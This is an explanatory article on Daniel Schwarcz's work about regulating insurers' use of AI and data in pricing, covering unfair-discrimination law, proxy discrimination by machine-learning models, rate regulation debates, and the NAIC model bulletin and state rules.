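# Daniel Schwarcz on regulating insurers' use of AI in pricing, underwriting and claims

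## What does US insurance law forbid, and what does Schwarcz say it misses?

Daniel Schwarcz is an American legal scholar who writes on insurance regulation and, increasingly, on insurers' use of artificial intelligence. He is the Fredrikson & Byron Professor of Law at Minnesota, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Dan Schwarcz* (2026). He represented insurers in private practice before he taught, and he wrote the casebook *Insurance Law and Regulation* with Kenneth Abraham. In September 2011 he told Congress that consumers often have no good way to compare policy terms, insurers' performance or even premiums, as ThinkAdvisor's *Insurance Professor* (2011) reported. He returns to the problem of missing information in his later work, where he argues that insurers' pricing can disadvantage people by race or income without anyone intending it, and that state regulators are not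 looking for this.

An insurer promises to pay for future losses, so it has to guess who will have them. If it charges everyone the same, high-risk customers buy more cover and low-risk customers leave, which raises the price for those who stay (adverse selection). Customers may also take less care if carelessness costs them nothing (moral hazard). And a rival that sorts customers more accurately can attract the low-risk ones. Insurers sort customers in underwriting, when they decide whether to cover an applicant and on what terms, and in rating, when they set the price from the applicant's characteristics. The two steps have become less distinct. Schwarcz (2020) writes in *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law* that insurers now use underwriting to place customers in dozens or even hundreds of price tiers. Claims handling comes later, when the insurer decides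 whether to pay for a loss and how much.

Most of the relevant law comes from the states. Congress confirmed their primacy in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, though some federal statutes also apply (the Affordable Care Act, for example, stops health insurers from using pre-existing conditions or gender). State commissioners draft common texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private non-profit. An NAIC model law binds no insurer until a state adopts it. But *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (Schwarcz, 2018) points out that state codes incorporate NAIC handbooks and manuals by reference, so when the NAIC revises a manual, it also revises the law.

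Nearly every state forbids "unfair discrimination" in insurance. On the traditional reading, an insurer discriminates unfairly when it treats people with the same expected cost differently. Nat Shapo, a lawyer and former regulator, quotes several of the state statutes in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020). Minnesota's prohibits a rate that "clearly fails to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses", expenses and risk. Charging a nineteen-year-old driver more than a forty-year-old is therefore fair discrimination in most states, if claims data support the difference.

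Civil rights law instead distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. A price can pass the insurance test and still have a disparate impact. In an invented example, drivers in one zip code cost an insurer $1,200 a year each in claims, drivers in another cost $800, and the insurer charges them those amounts. If 60% of its Black customers and 20% of its white customers live in the higher-cost area, its Black customers pay $1,040 on average and its white customers $880. Black customers pay 18% more on average, even though the insurer never asked about race and every premium matches expected cost.

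### A survey of 51 jurisdictions

Many insurance scholars assumed that every state at least outlawed pricing by race itself. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz tested that assumption in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014). They collected the statutes of the fifty states and the District of Columbia as of 2012, for nine traits (race, national origin, religion, gender, age, sexual orientation, credit score, genetics and zip code) and five lines of insurance (auto, property and casualty, life, health and disability). They then scored each of the 2,295 combinations of jurisdiction, trait and line. A statute permitting use of the trait scored −1, and silence scored 0. A general ban on unfair discrimination that named no trait scored 1. A weak limit on a named trait scored 2, a strong limit scored 3, and an outright ban on using the trait to set rates scored 4. Where a general and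 a specific statute overlapped, they usually scored the specific one. Court and agency rulings changed only sixteen of the scores.

They had predicted that every jurisdiction would ban insurers from using race, but only twelve did so in all five lines of insurance. Twenty-three states had no ban in auto insurance, seventeen had none in property and casualty insurance (which includes homeowners' policies), and more than half the jurisdictions had none in life, health or disability insurance. Where there was no ban, a general unfair-discrimination statute usually still applied, and all but five states had one specifically for life insurance, but such a statute requires only actuarial support. The article doesn't directly count the places with no restriction specific to race. Its closest figure is for property and casualty insurance, where thirty-four states and the District of Columbia limited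 or banned the use of race, which leaves sixteen states that did neither.

State rules on other traits varied as much. Nine states banned the use of gender in auto insurance, while every jurisdiction but Montana expressly permitted it in life insurance. Only Massachusetts and Mississippi banned the use of zip code in property and casualty insurance.

Avraham and colleagues suspected that almost no insurer still priced openly by race, and they explained the gaps partly by suggesting that legislators saw no need to forbid what nobody did. Their survey is therefore better evidence of legislators' inattention than of insurers' conduct. They also warned that insurers may easily satisfy the intermediate limits with a statistical correlation, so the distinction that matters is between an outright ban and everything else.

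Its scores describe the law as it stood in 2012. Since then, the NAIC set up a committee on race and insurance in 2020, Colorado passed SB21-169, a law on insurers' data and algorithms, in 2021, and the NAIC issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023.

### What regulators leave unexamined

Schwarcz wrote in 2020 that even the strict statutes cover only part of the problem, because states interpret a ban on using race to mean only that an insurer may not put race into its model or deliberately build a substitute for it. Insurers used such a substitute in the mid-twentieth century, when they "red-lined" Black neighbourhoods and refused to cover anyone living there. States do not consider whether a neutral factor disadvantages one group more than others. The Texas Supreme Court interpreted Texas law the same way in a 2011 case over credit scores.

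There is good evidence that neutral factors raise prices more for some minority groups. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission found that credit-based scores raised the expected price of car insurance by about 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. Schwarcz argues that such gaps matter even when the price is accurate. Most states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and mortgage lenders require home insurance, so an expensive policy can keep someone from a job or a house.

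It is harder to settle whether the prices are accurate. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica gathered quotes in four states for a hypothetical thirty-year-old teacher with a safe driving record and excellent credit. It found higher prices in mostly minority zip codes than in white ones, although insurers' losses in the minority areas were similar or lower. Schwarcz suspects "price optimization", or charging more to customers who are unlikely to shop around. He grants the industry's main objection, which is that ProPublica compared individual insurers' quotes with the whole industry's losses, so a given insurer's own customers in those areas might really have cost it more. Missouri was one of the four states, and Shapo cites a study by its insurance department that attributed higher urban rates there entirely to higher payouts. The study doesn't show that prices in the other three states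 were fair, but it weakens the inference that a higher quote is an unfair one.

Outsiders could test this if they had the data, but Schwarcz accuses regulators of suppressing it. Insurers refuse to record customers' race, and many states forbid them to. Insurers do report premiums and losses to "statistical agents", firms that pool the data so that everyone can predict losses, but the agents sell only industry-wide totals. They have refused to give state regulators figures for single insurers, and Texas dropped the arrangement after one such refusal. An NAIC working group once defined in detail the data it would need to study how auto insurers treat poor and minority customers, but the proposal failed at the last minute. As a result, neither critics nor insurers can show the public whether a given company's prices track its risks. That is much the effect Schwarcz describes, though "suppress"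 is a strong word for a mixture of private contracts, industry resistance and laws whose stated purpose was to stop insurers from discriminating on purpose.

### The case against approving rates

Regulators focus on prices instead. State laws prohibit rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Virtually all states require insurers to file documents when they change rates, and some require approval first. In *Ending Public Utility Style Rate Regulation in Insurance*, Schwarcz (2018) argued for abolishing this system, and he restated the argument two years later as the first half of his civil rights proposal.

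In the early twentieth century, insurers set their rates together, on the theory that they needed one another's data to predict losses and would otherwise cut prices until they failed. States tolerated the collusion and regulated the resulting prices much as they regulated those of railways and water companies. Insurers kept publishing joint "advisory rates" until the early 1990s, when states began to prohibit them. Today insurers share very little beyond aggregate data on past losses. Schwarcz says this sharing helps competition because it lets a new insurer price policies in a market where it has no loss data of its own. With many firms competing, he sees no more reason for officials to check insurers' prices than to check grocers' prices.

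He also doubts that officials can do it. About forty states have no more than three actuaries to review rate filings, and the analysts who do most of the reading are often straight out of college. He writes that many departments simply approve what they receive. Others hand the first review to contractors or NAIC staff, which lets private parties make policy in the state's name.

Schwarcz cites Illinois as evidence that a state can manage without a rating law. The Illinois legislature let its law lapse in August 1971, and Insurance Journal's *Illinois Considers Slaughtering the Golden Goose of Competition* (2023) described Illinois as the only state without one. Schwarcz reports that auto and homeowners' premiums there are generally lower than elsewhere, with many competing insurers and ordinary profits, but the study he relies on for this dates from 2002. A bill before the Illinois House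 in March 2023 proposed to bring back prior approval for car insurance rates.

Shearer (2026) gives the fullest rebuttal in *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility*, arguing that early legislators regulated rates because they thought of insurance as a quasi-public business and because competition distorted prices. New insurers undercut the market and then went bankrupt, while established ones bid up agents' commissions and passed on the cost. Shearer finds the same overspending today. Property and casualty insurers paid out an average of 72.7% of premiums in claims from 2014 to 2024, compared with about 80% from 1980 to 2000, and Shearer estimates the excess at over $100 billion a year.

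That is hard to reconcile with Schwarcz's claim that most of these markets are "extremely competitive" on price. It also raises doubts about rate regulation, because the gap opened even though most states had the power to reject high rates throughout that decade. Shearer wants commissioners to use that power more often, but Schwarcz says they lack the capacity this would require.

### What he would put in its place

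Schwarcz's first reform would have states repeal their ban on excessive, inadequate and unfairly discriminatory rates, along with their power to disapprove rate changes. Solvency rules already serve the purpose of the ban on inadequate rates.

The second is disclosure, modeled on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a 1970s federal law that makes lenders publish data on each mortgage application. Each insurer would report every transaction with the premium, the coverage, the claims paid, and the customer's zip code, income and membership of protected groups. The claims figures go beyond what mortgage lenders disclose. They are important because they would let anyone compare what a single insurer collects from a group with what it pays out to that group, which ProPublica could not do. Insurers object that the data would reveal trade secrets. Schwarcz answers that rivals could not reconstruct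 an insurer's pricing model because the published files would leave out most of what goes into it, such as credit and driving history. If regulators feared that insurers would use the data to match prices, they could delay publication for several years.

Third, he would let private parties sue for disparate impact, as borrowers can sue lenders. The plaintiff first shows that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately. The insurer must then show a legitimate business need. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would serve as well. Schwarcz adapts the second step to insurance by treating a factor as legitimate if it predicts the frequency or size of claims even after controlling for the protected trait. An insurer would lose if the practice tracks willingness to pay, or the chance of selling the customer something else,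 rather than risk. It would also lose if the factor predicts claims mainly because it stands in for the protected trait, which he calls proxy discrimination, or if an equally effective and less harmful alternative exists. To test for proxy discrimination, a statistician re-estimates the insurer's model with the protected trait included and checks how much predictive power the disputed factor keeps.

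This proposal is more modest than its title suggests. It would still allow the zip-code prices in the invented example above if location predicted claims among Black and white drivers alike, unless something like a device that records mileage and braking could predict them as well with less harm. The repeal would also remove the unfair-discrimination standard, which several states have used to prohibit price optimization. Under Schwarcz's scheme, a loyal customer whose insurer overcharges for that loyalty would have a legal claim only if the practice fell disproportionately on a protected group. Other loyal customers would have to rely on shopping around, which they tend not to do.

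### The actuarial reply

Insurers and their lawyers answer that the law already draws the right line. Shapo describes two steps. First, rates must follow expected cost. Shapo traces this rule to 1945, when Congress pressed the states to adopt cost-based pricing by threatening to apply federal antitrust law to insurers. Second, legislatures may make exceptions for particular factors, such as race or credit history, when study shows that a factor's social unfairness outweighs its predictive value. "There is no third step," Shapo writes, and disparate impact would add one. Insurers also do not have to explain why a factor works. In 1983, a Florida appeals court allowed sex and marital status as rating factors without proof that they cause accidents, because the test was whether they predicted accurately.

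Schwarcz describes current law in much the same way. But his complaint is about what the law should be, and the history of 1945 does not settle that. Shapo's practical objection has more force. He argues that applying a second standard to every factor would leave insurers unable to tell which prices are lawful. Schwarcz's modified test partly addresses this, because it protects factors that predict risk in their own right and does not require a causal explanation. However, an insurer could not run the test without data on race that many states forbid it to hold, and a plaintiff's expert could always propose another alternative model.

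Shapo would have legislatures make such judgements one factor at a time. That works for credit scores and zip codes, which a legislator can name. Schwarcz expects it to fail with machine learning, because a model that can't use an obvious substitute for a banned trait will rely on a less obvious one.

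## Why does he expect machine learning to find stand-ins for forbidden traits?

Schwarcz worked out this prediction with Anya Prince, a law professor at the University of Iowa. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), they define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. A rule that meets only the first condition has a disparate impact, which may be unfair for other reasons, but it is not proxy discrimination.

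Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, and so to carry a variant. Membership predicts claims for this reason, and members would not cost more to insure than non-members with the same genes, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Charging members more also raises prices for Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz think membership is probably not a proxy for race, because members would still cost more than non-members of the same race.

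Proxy discrimination used to be deliberate, as when insurers redlined Black neighbourhoods. The insurer in the Facebook example wants only to predict claims. Its staff may not know that the model uses the group, or may know but not realise that the group reveals anything about genes. Prince and Schwarcz assume that software has no intentions of its own, so they consider the discrimination intentional only if someone builds it in, or knows about it and keeps using the model.

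They call the unintentional kind "virtually inevitable" under certain conditions because of how a model learns. An insurer supplies data on past customers, including what each one cost in claims, and the program searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts that cost. A human analyst would choose variables to match a hypothesis, such as that smokers die younger, but the program has no hypothesis and takes no account of why an input predicts cost.

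Suppose the law requires an insurer to remove one trait from its data. If other inputs capture the same information more directly, the predictions are no worse. If they don't, the trait is "directly predictive", and removing it makes the predictions less accurate. The program then gives weight to inputs correlated with the trait simply because they reduce the error. The insurer can withhold the obvious ones, such as family history of a disease, but television viewing, spending and location data may still partly substitute for the trait.

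### The effect in numbers

An invented example shows how far a proxy can undo a ban. An insurer has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 carry a gene variant and will cost $3,000 each. The other 9,000 will cost $1,000 each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average, $1,200. But it knows who belongs to an online group that 60% of the carriers (600 people) and 5% of the others (450 people) have joined. The 1,050 members cost about $2,143 each on average and the 8,950 non-members about $1,089, so an insurer that sets prices with a model trained on these data will charge members roughly $1,050 more.

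Yet membership doesn't change anyone's cost. A carrier costs $3,000 and a non-carrier $1,000, whether or not they join, so membership predicts nothing once the model includes the variant. When a model leaves out a real predictor, it attributes that predictor's effect to variables correlated with it, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. The variant adds $2,000 to a person's cost, and carriers make up 57.1% of members but 4.5% of non-members. Multiplying $2,000 by the difference between those shares gives the same $1,050.

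Carriers now pay about $1,721 on average and everyone else about $1,142. If the insurer bought a second, equally accurate signal, such as a shopping pattern, that was linked to the first only through the variant, those averages would become about $2,029 and $1,108. Each further source of data would move prices closer to the $3,000 and $1,000 the insurer would have charged without the ban.

### When a trait predicts directly

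The risk depends on why the forbidden trait predicts the outcome. In what Prince and Schwarcz call causal proxy discrimination, the trait itself causes the outcome. Their clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease. Nearly everyone with enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence develops the disease, and nobody with fewer does. No other fact about a person can replace the genetic test result, so a model without it will use any data that correlates with it, such as visits to a support group's website.

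In opaque proxy discrimination, a forbidden trait predicts the outcome for reasons that nobody can yet measure well. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men, partly because they drive more carefully, but most insurers have little data on how carefully anyone drives. If a state bans pricing by sex, a model will tend to use proxies for sex. That could change as more drivers accept telematics (devices that record speed and braking), since insurers could then charge for careless driving directly.

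The risk is lowest in indirect proxy discrimination, where the trait is predictive only because it stands in for something measurable that is missing from the data. Suppose an employer has a legitimate reason to hire tall people but doesn't know applicants' heights. Its model might use Netflix viewing as a proxy for sex, because men are taller on average. Once the employer adds heights to the data, a proxy for sex no longer improves the model's predictions. More data can solve the problem in this case, but it usually makes the proxies more accurate when the link is causal or opaque.

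Most traits work in several of these ways at once. Women outlive men partly because of hormones, social roles that are hard to quantify, and habits such as smoking that an insurer could record. Prince and Schwarcz concede that it is "immensely difficult, if not impossible" to say in advance how likely a particular model is to use proxies.

### A test on credit scores

Schwarcz had already helped to test one suspected proxy. Critics of credit-based insurance scores say the scores predict car claims because they stand in for income. This is plausible, since poorer customers may be more likely to claim for a loss only slightly above their deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, studied households that had bought both auto and home policies from one US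 insurer. In the 2017 journal version, they note that earlier researchers had measured income only by area. The three also used the median income of each household's census tract, but the home policies gave them the insured value of each home as a second, household-level measure.

If the score were a proxy for income, it should predict claims less well in a model that also includes income. They found that the score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard actuarial model of claim risk. Prince and Schwarcz accept the result, and add that much of the evidence suggests credit scores predict claims because they reflect how careful people are. So a factor can disadvantage poorer customers without being a proxy for poverty, in which case it does not meet the definition.

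The study covers one insurer and does not address race. Its sample probably also left out many of the poorest drivers, because renters have no dwelling to insure. It tested a conventional model with a single disputed score, which is much easier to check than a machine-learning model with thousands of inputs.

### Why two familiar remedies fail

Legislators often ban the obvious proxies along with the trait. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which covers employers and health insurers, bars the use of genetic test results, family history and visits to genetic counsellors. Some states ban credit scores or zip codes in insurance. Prince and Schwarcz think such bans can stop a person who is looking for a substitute, because people use substitutes they can think of. A model may instead build a proxy by combining someone's location, browsing and shopping, none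 of which looks suspicious alone, so an examiner who reads the list of inputs won't see it.

The second remedy is disparate impact liability, which applies in employment and housing but generally not under state insurance law. An insurer whose model predicts claims can easily show a business necessity, because a proxy by definition helps the model predict. A plaintiff will also struggle to find a less discriminatory alternative that works as well when the proxy carries information that no permitted input provides more directly.

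In the same year, Schwarcz proposed letting customers sue insurers for disparate impact. This is consistent with his article with Prince because they reject such liability only "as it is currently constructed", and his civil rights proposal changes the defence by adding a test for proxies. An insurer that used membership of the online group in the invented example would satisfy the ordinary defence, since membership predicts claims, but would fail his test.

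The change fixes the logic, but the test is still hard to apply in practice. Running it on the Facebook group would require a large sample of customers' genetic results, which privacy rules keep from insurers. Prince and Schwarcz also note that some models use more than 70,000 variables, and that correcting a complex model for proxies could become "immensely complicated". His test suits a lawsuit over one named factor, such as a credit score, better than one over a whole model.

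### Life insurance and catastrophe models

Schwarcz's objection to machine learning depends on the kind of insurance. On the Risky Science Podcast in 2026, he contrasted life insurance with models of wildfire and other catastrophes. Insurers are not allowed to price life insurance by race, but he said that race predicts longevity in most contexts even after controlling for other factors. If an insurer gives a general-purpose model all its data, the model will therefore predict better partly by finding proxies for race. He thinks this could happen in "a million different ways" and that the insurer might never notice.

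He would generally leave catastrophe models alone. Homeowners can learn from an accurate price how exposed they are, and it gives them a reason to reduce the danger. Insurers once had only one or two such models, and he expects AI to produce more, so that companies compete on how they assess each property. He sees no comparable risk of a proxy for race or income when a model measures the danger to a particular plot of land.

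The contrast follows from the 2020 framework. If a model has good data on a property's physical exposure to fire, the owner's race should add little or nothing to the prediction. Prices could still have a disparate impact if minority owners live in more dangerous places, but that would not be proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz would expect proxies in life insurance if nobody can fully measure the reasons Black and white Americans differ in life expectancy.

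His remark about longevity weakens their Facebook example, though. They assumed that variables such as income and access to healthcare explain racial differences in life expectancy, so they said the group was probably not a proxy for race. If race still predicts longevity after controlling for such variables, a model could charge members of a largely Black group more partly because of their race.

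### How inevitable is it?

Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "inevitable" only when the forbidden trait is directly predictive and nobody corrects the model. The claim is then true almost by definition, given enough data that correlate with the trait. For indirect links, they say only that it is possible. They document no insurer whose model has done it. Their closest real case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it used proxies for sex on applicants' résumés to favour men.

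The argument is strongest for genes and health, where the trait plainly affects cost and nothing else captures it. It is less certain for race in car insurance. Lawrence Powell, an insurance economist at the University of Alabama, addressed this at a hearing of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which drafts model laws for the states. According to NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Draft Minutes* (2020), he had seen no evidence that people crash more because they belong to a protected class, and he attributed differences in losses largely to where people live and drive. If he is right, a proxy for race would add little to a model with good data on location. But he also reported that only about 5% of insured drivers used telematics, so most insurers still lacked the most direct measure of how people drive.

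George Keiser, a North Dakota legislator, said that in a large enough sample, almost any factor will show a statistically significant correlation with race. A correlation of 0.1 can be significant but account for only 1% of the variation. Keiser was arguing against a disparate impact standard, and Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires more than correlation with race. Still, the definition covers any factor whose usefulness derives "at least in part" from its link to the forbidden trait, with no minimum. Read literally, it could cover a factor that owes 1% of its predictive power to race. A regulator would need a threshold, and the article doesn't include one.

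### The fight over the definition

The same hearing was about what the term should mean. Claire Howard of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for insurers, said that courts use the idea of a proxy to prove disparate treatment, so a plaintiff must show a discriminatory purpose. The label matters because courts can award compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. Shapo agreed that intent should be the test. He argued that a factor is useful because it predicts losses, and that insurers neither know nor care what race their customers are.

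That describes insurers' motives, but it doesn't answer the argument about models. In the invented example, membership in the online group predicts losses very well, but only because it identifies carriers. Prince told the legislators that under an intent standard an insurer could use a factor that perfectly predicts race and provides no other information about risk.

Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, wanted a broader definition of proxy discrimination than Prince's. He treated it and disparate impact as the same thing, and said that removing a factor's correlation with race makes prices more accurate. Powell called this false, because removing the correlation takes information out of the model. Powell is right in the invented example, since an insurer that ignores the group predicts costs less well. Prince accepted that accuracy might fall slightly. She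 replied that legislators accept such a loss whenever they forbid a trait that predicts claims, and that a proxy undoes their decision. For instance, a state that stops insurers from charging victims of domestic violence more has decided that the higher risk should not matter.

Part of the disagreement is only about how to define proxy discrimination. Slides in the meeting materials of the NAIC (2021) list five definitions. The Federal Trade Commission's definition covers a variable that acts "in whole or in part" as a statistical proxy for an excluded one, such as race or income. Like Prince and Schwarcz's definition, it doesn't depend on intent.

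The definition that NCOIL's committee adopted on March 5, 2021 covers only "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for a protected trait to deny someone insurance or a better price (NCOIL 2021). The protected traits it lists are race, color, creed, national origin and sexual orientation. Matt Lehman, NCOIL's president, thought it vital that the definition include an intentional act, according to NCOIL's minutes of the meeting. The text then went to the executive committee for a final vote in April. In any state that enacted it, the definition would also govern insurance regulations and official guidance.

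This definition covers redlining but leaves out the unintentional discrimination that Prince and Schwarcz expect from machine learning. It would not cover the insurer in their Facebook example, because the insurer did not intend to discriminate and genetic information is not on the list. An intent standard also gives insurers a reason not to test their models, since a company that finds a proxy and keeps using it looks guiltier than one that never checked.

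## What rules does he propose, and how close do the NAIC and the states come?

If a model can build a proxy from almost any data, a state can't prevent this by banning a list of proxies. In the last part of their 2020 article, Prince and Schwarcz offer five other approaches to choose from, because they think the right choice depends on the setting and the law's goal. Four of them restrict or expose what an insurer's model does, and the other gives the model more data. The approaches differ widely in how much they reduce accuracy.

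### Allowing only approved factors

Insurers can normally use any factor that the law doesn't forbid. A state could reverse this and let them use only factors it has approved. The Affordable Care Act does this for health insurance. Insurers subject to it may vary premiums only by how many people a policy covers, where they live, how old they are and whether they smoke. California's Proposition 103 similarly limits car insurers to driving record, mileage, years of driving experience, and anything the insurance commissioner adds that has "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Commissioners have added the type of vehicle, driver training and marital status.

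A model limited to four facts about a customer has little to build a proxy from. It also loses most of its advantage in accuracy, and Prince and Schwarcz accept that AI would become "almost completely useless" compared with older statistical methods. Low-risk customers may then leave rather than subsidise others, so the approach works best where insurance is compulsory. Insurers may also find other ways to avoid expensive customers. Some health insurers have responded to the Affordable Care Act by designing benefits that put off sick people or by targeting advertising at healthy ones.

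An approved list doesn't correct faults in the factors on it, either. According to Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, a presenter told an NAIC working group that police may write more speeding tickets in some communities because they patrol them more heavily. If so, a driving record, the first factor on California's list, exaggerates the risk of drivers in those communities. The presenter added that a mathematical analysis of the data would not reveal the problem.

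Schwarcz wants to stop officials from approving rates but would consider letting them approve factors, which is a different power. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 applicants cost an insurer $12 million. The insurer collects $12 million whether it charges everyone $1,200 or charges members of the online group about $1,050 more than non-members, so an official who checks only whether rates are too high or too low overall has no reason to prefer either plan. Approving factors would let the official decide whether group membership may affect the price, while leaving the overall level to competition.

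Schwarcz trusts competition to keep that level down, but competition can't be relied on to remove proxies, because an insurer that uses a good one can take low-risk customers from its rivals. His other objection to rate review, that insurance departments lack the staff, applies to both powers, because someone would have to judge why each proposed factor predicts claims. California exercises both, since Proposition 103 also requires insurers to get approval before they change their rates.

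### Controlling for the forbidden trait

Prince and Schwarcz take a narrower remedy from a 2011 paper by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. It removes the proxy effect and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. As in Schwarcz's test for proxies, the insurer first re-estimates its model with the forbidden trait included. In the invented example, the model then predicts a cost of $1,000 for everyone and adds $2,000 for carriers of the gene variant. Membership in the online group adds nothing.

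The insurer can't charge carriers more, so it next gives every applicant the same value for the variant, which is the population average. One applicant in ten is a carrier:

Price = $1,000 + ($2,000 × 0.10) + ($0 × membership) = $1,200

Everyone pays $1,200. If the insurer deleted the variant from the re-estimated model, everyone would pay $1,000, and it would collect $10 million to cover $12 million in claims. Other factors keep the predictive power they have independently of the variant. If smokers cost $500 more whether or not they carried the variant, the insurer could still charge them $500 more.

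The method makes prices less accurate, since genetic carriers pay $1,800 less than they cost to insure and everyone else pays $200 more. A legislature creates this subsidy when it forbids genetic pricing, so the method gives up only the information that the law meant to exclude. This makes it the most precise of the five, at least in theory.

Prince and Schwarcz call this method "promising" but list serious difficulties. As with Schwarcz's test, insurers lack the data, and the calculation is hard for a complex model. An insurer that learned how strongly race or a gene predicts claims might also be tempted to use that trait deliberately. If a state required the method, a company could argue in court that the government was forcing it to treat people differently by race. Regulators may also be unable to tell whether an insurer has done the calculation properly.

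### More data, disclosure and causal explanations

Giving a model more data usually makes it more accurate, but this removes only the proxies for measurable facts and makes the other proxies more precise. Customers also lose privacy, and Prince and Schwarcz doubt that the trade is worthwhile. A state could not combine this approach with a short list of approved factors, but it could combine either one with the remaining approaches.

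Disclosure doesn't reduce accuracy. Firms would report how their models affect protected groups, much as mortgage lenders already do. These figures can show disparate impact but can't prove that a proxy caused it, though the pattern may suggest one. Prince and Schwarcz imagine two similar employers that use AI to hire. One pays for its workers' health insurance and the other has them buy their own. If the first hired far fewer people who had taken genetic tests than the second did, its model would probably be using a proxy for genetic risk, because only the first employer saves money by avoiding that risk. Prince and Schwarcz expect disclosure to achieve little unless a state pairs it with a stronger measure.

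A state could also require insurers to give a plausible causal explanation for the variables a model relies on most. Suppose a life insurer's software analyses photographs of applicants. Stained teeth suggest smoking, which shortens lives, but nobody could explain why a hairstyle would predict an early death. The insurer would have to give up variables that predict well for reasons no one understands, and much of the benefit of machine learning comes from finding such variables.

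A variable can cause an outcome and still act partly as a proxy for a forbidden trait, though Prince and Schwarcz write that it cannot. Smoking causes early death, but if smokers were also more likely to carry a gene that insurers may not consider, a model without the gene would attribute part of the gene's effect to smoking and overcharge smokers. Requiring a causal explanation can screen out variables such as hairstyle, but only controlling for the gene would correct the premium charged for smoking.

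New York's Department of Financial Services had already taken up the causal approach in January 2019, when it warned life insurers that outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality could lead to unfair discrimination.

### The model bulletin

Prince and Schwarcz thought the NAIC was far behind. In a footnote, they criticised its 2019 draft white paper on how regulators should review predictive models. Under the draft, regulators were to consider whether a model's data were "unfairly discriminatory", a standard that on its own requires only that the data have an actuarial relationship with claims. They found it remarkable that the draft did not identify proxy discrimination by algorithms as a risk or address whether it might break state law.

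In its August 2020 principles on AI, the NAIC encouraged insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination (Hilton, 2023, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*). The model bulletin it adopted on December 4, 2023 recommends those principles as guidance but does not define proxy discrimination (NAIC, 2023).

Regulators who issue the bulletin tell insurers to maintain a written programme for any AI that makes or supports decisions on regulated matters, from marketing to claims. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. Insurers should keep an inventory of predictive models, document where the data came from, and check whether a model has become less accurate since training (model drift). The programme should include a way of telling affected customers that AI is in use. Regulators expect all this, but only "encourage" insurers to test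 for errors, bias and unfair discrimination.

Many insurers buy their data and models, so the bulletin also covers vendors. An insurer should investigate a vendor before relying on it and, "where appropriate and available", should secure contract terms that allow audits and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. *In the Big Top Spotlight*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, notes a late change clarifying that insurers would audit vendors only as far as their contracts allowed.

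The bulletin lets insurers match their controls to their own assessment of the risk to consumers, and show that they comply with the law by methods it doesn't mention.

Of the five remedies, the bulletin comes closest to disclosure, but insurers disclose only to examiners who ask, not to the public. It doesn't limit insurers to approved factors, require causal explanations or make them control for a protected trait. Its stated aim is to prevent "adverse consumer outcomes", which it defines as harmful decisions that violate existing insurance standards. In the invented example, members of the online group cost insurers more on average, so an insurer could probably follow every recommendation and still charge them more, unless a statute specifically restricted genetic information or proxies for it.

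Insurers objected that the bulletin's use of the word "bias" made it too demanding. The draft used the word in five places, although regulators had already removed it from the definitions. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, said this created a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws". Birny Birnbaum, the consumer advocate, suggested replacing the word with "unfair discrimination". Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, preferred to delete it because regulators did not agree on what it meant. The committee kept the word, and Iowa abstained. The bulletin therefore recommends "bias analysis and minimization" without defining bias. Klarkowski had a point about that, whether or not removing the word was the right remedy.

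By May 1, 2026, twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had issued the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance. The other twenty-two states had neither.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado's SB21-169 addresses outcomes by restricting insurers' use of external consumer data (information from outside the insurance application, such as credit or purchasing records) and of models that rely on it. The law covers data that correlate with race, sex, disability or another listed trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. The outcome is unfair, whether or not the insurer intended it, if it "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses.

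Much of the statute's effect depends on what counts as "reasonable". If race predicts longevity in its own right, as Schwarcz believes, a life insurer with a very good proxy for race might charge Black customers more by exactly the difference in their expected claims. Read literally, the statute would permit this clear case of proxy discrimination, because the outcome doesn't exceed its correlation with losses. A regulator could reply that a correlation isn't reasonable if it exists only because of race, which would bring the law close to Schwarcz's test.

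Since November 2023, the state's first regulation under the statute has required life insurers that use external consumer data to maintain a governance and risk management framework (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Amendments that took effect on October 15, 2025 extended the requirement to car and health insurers.

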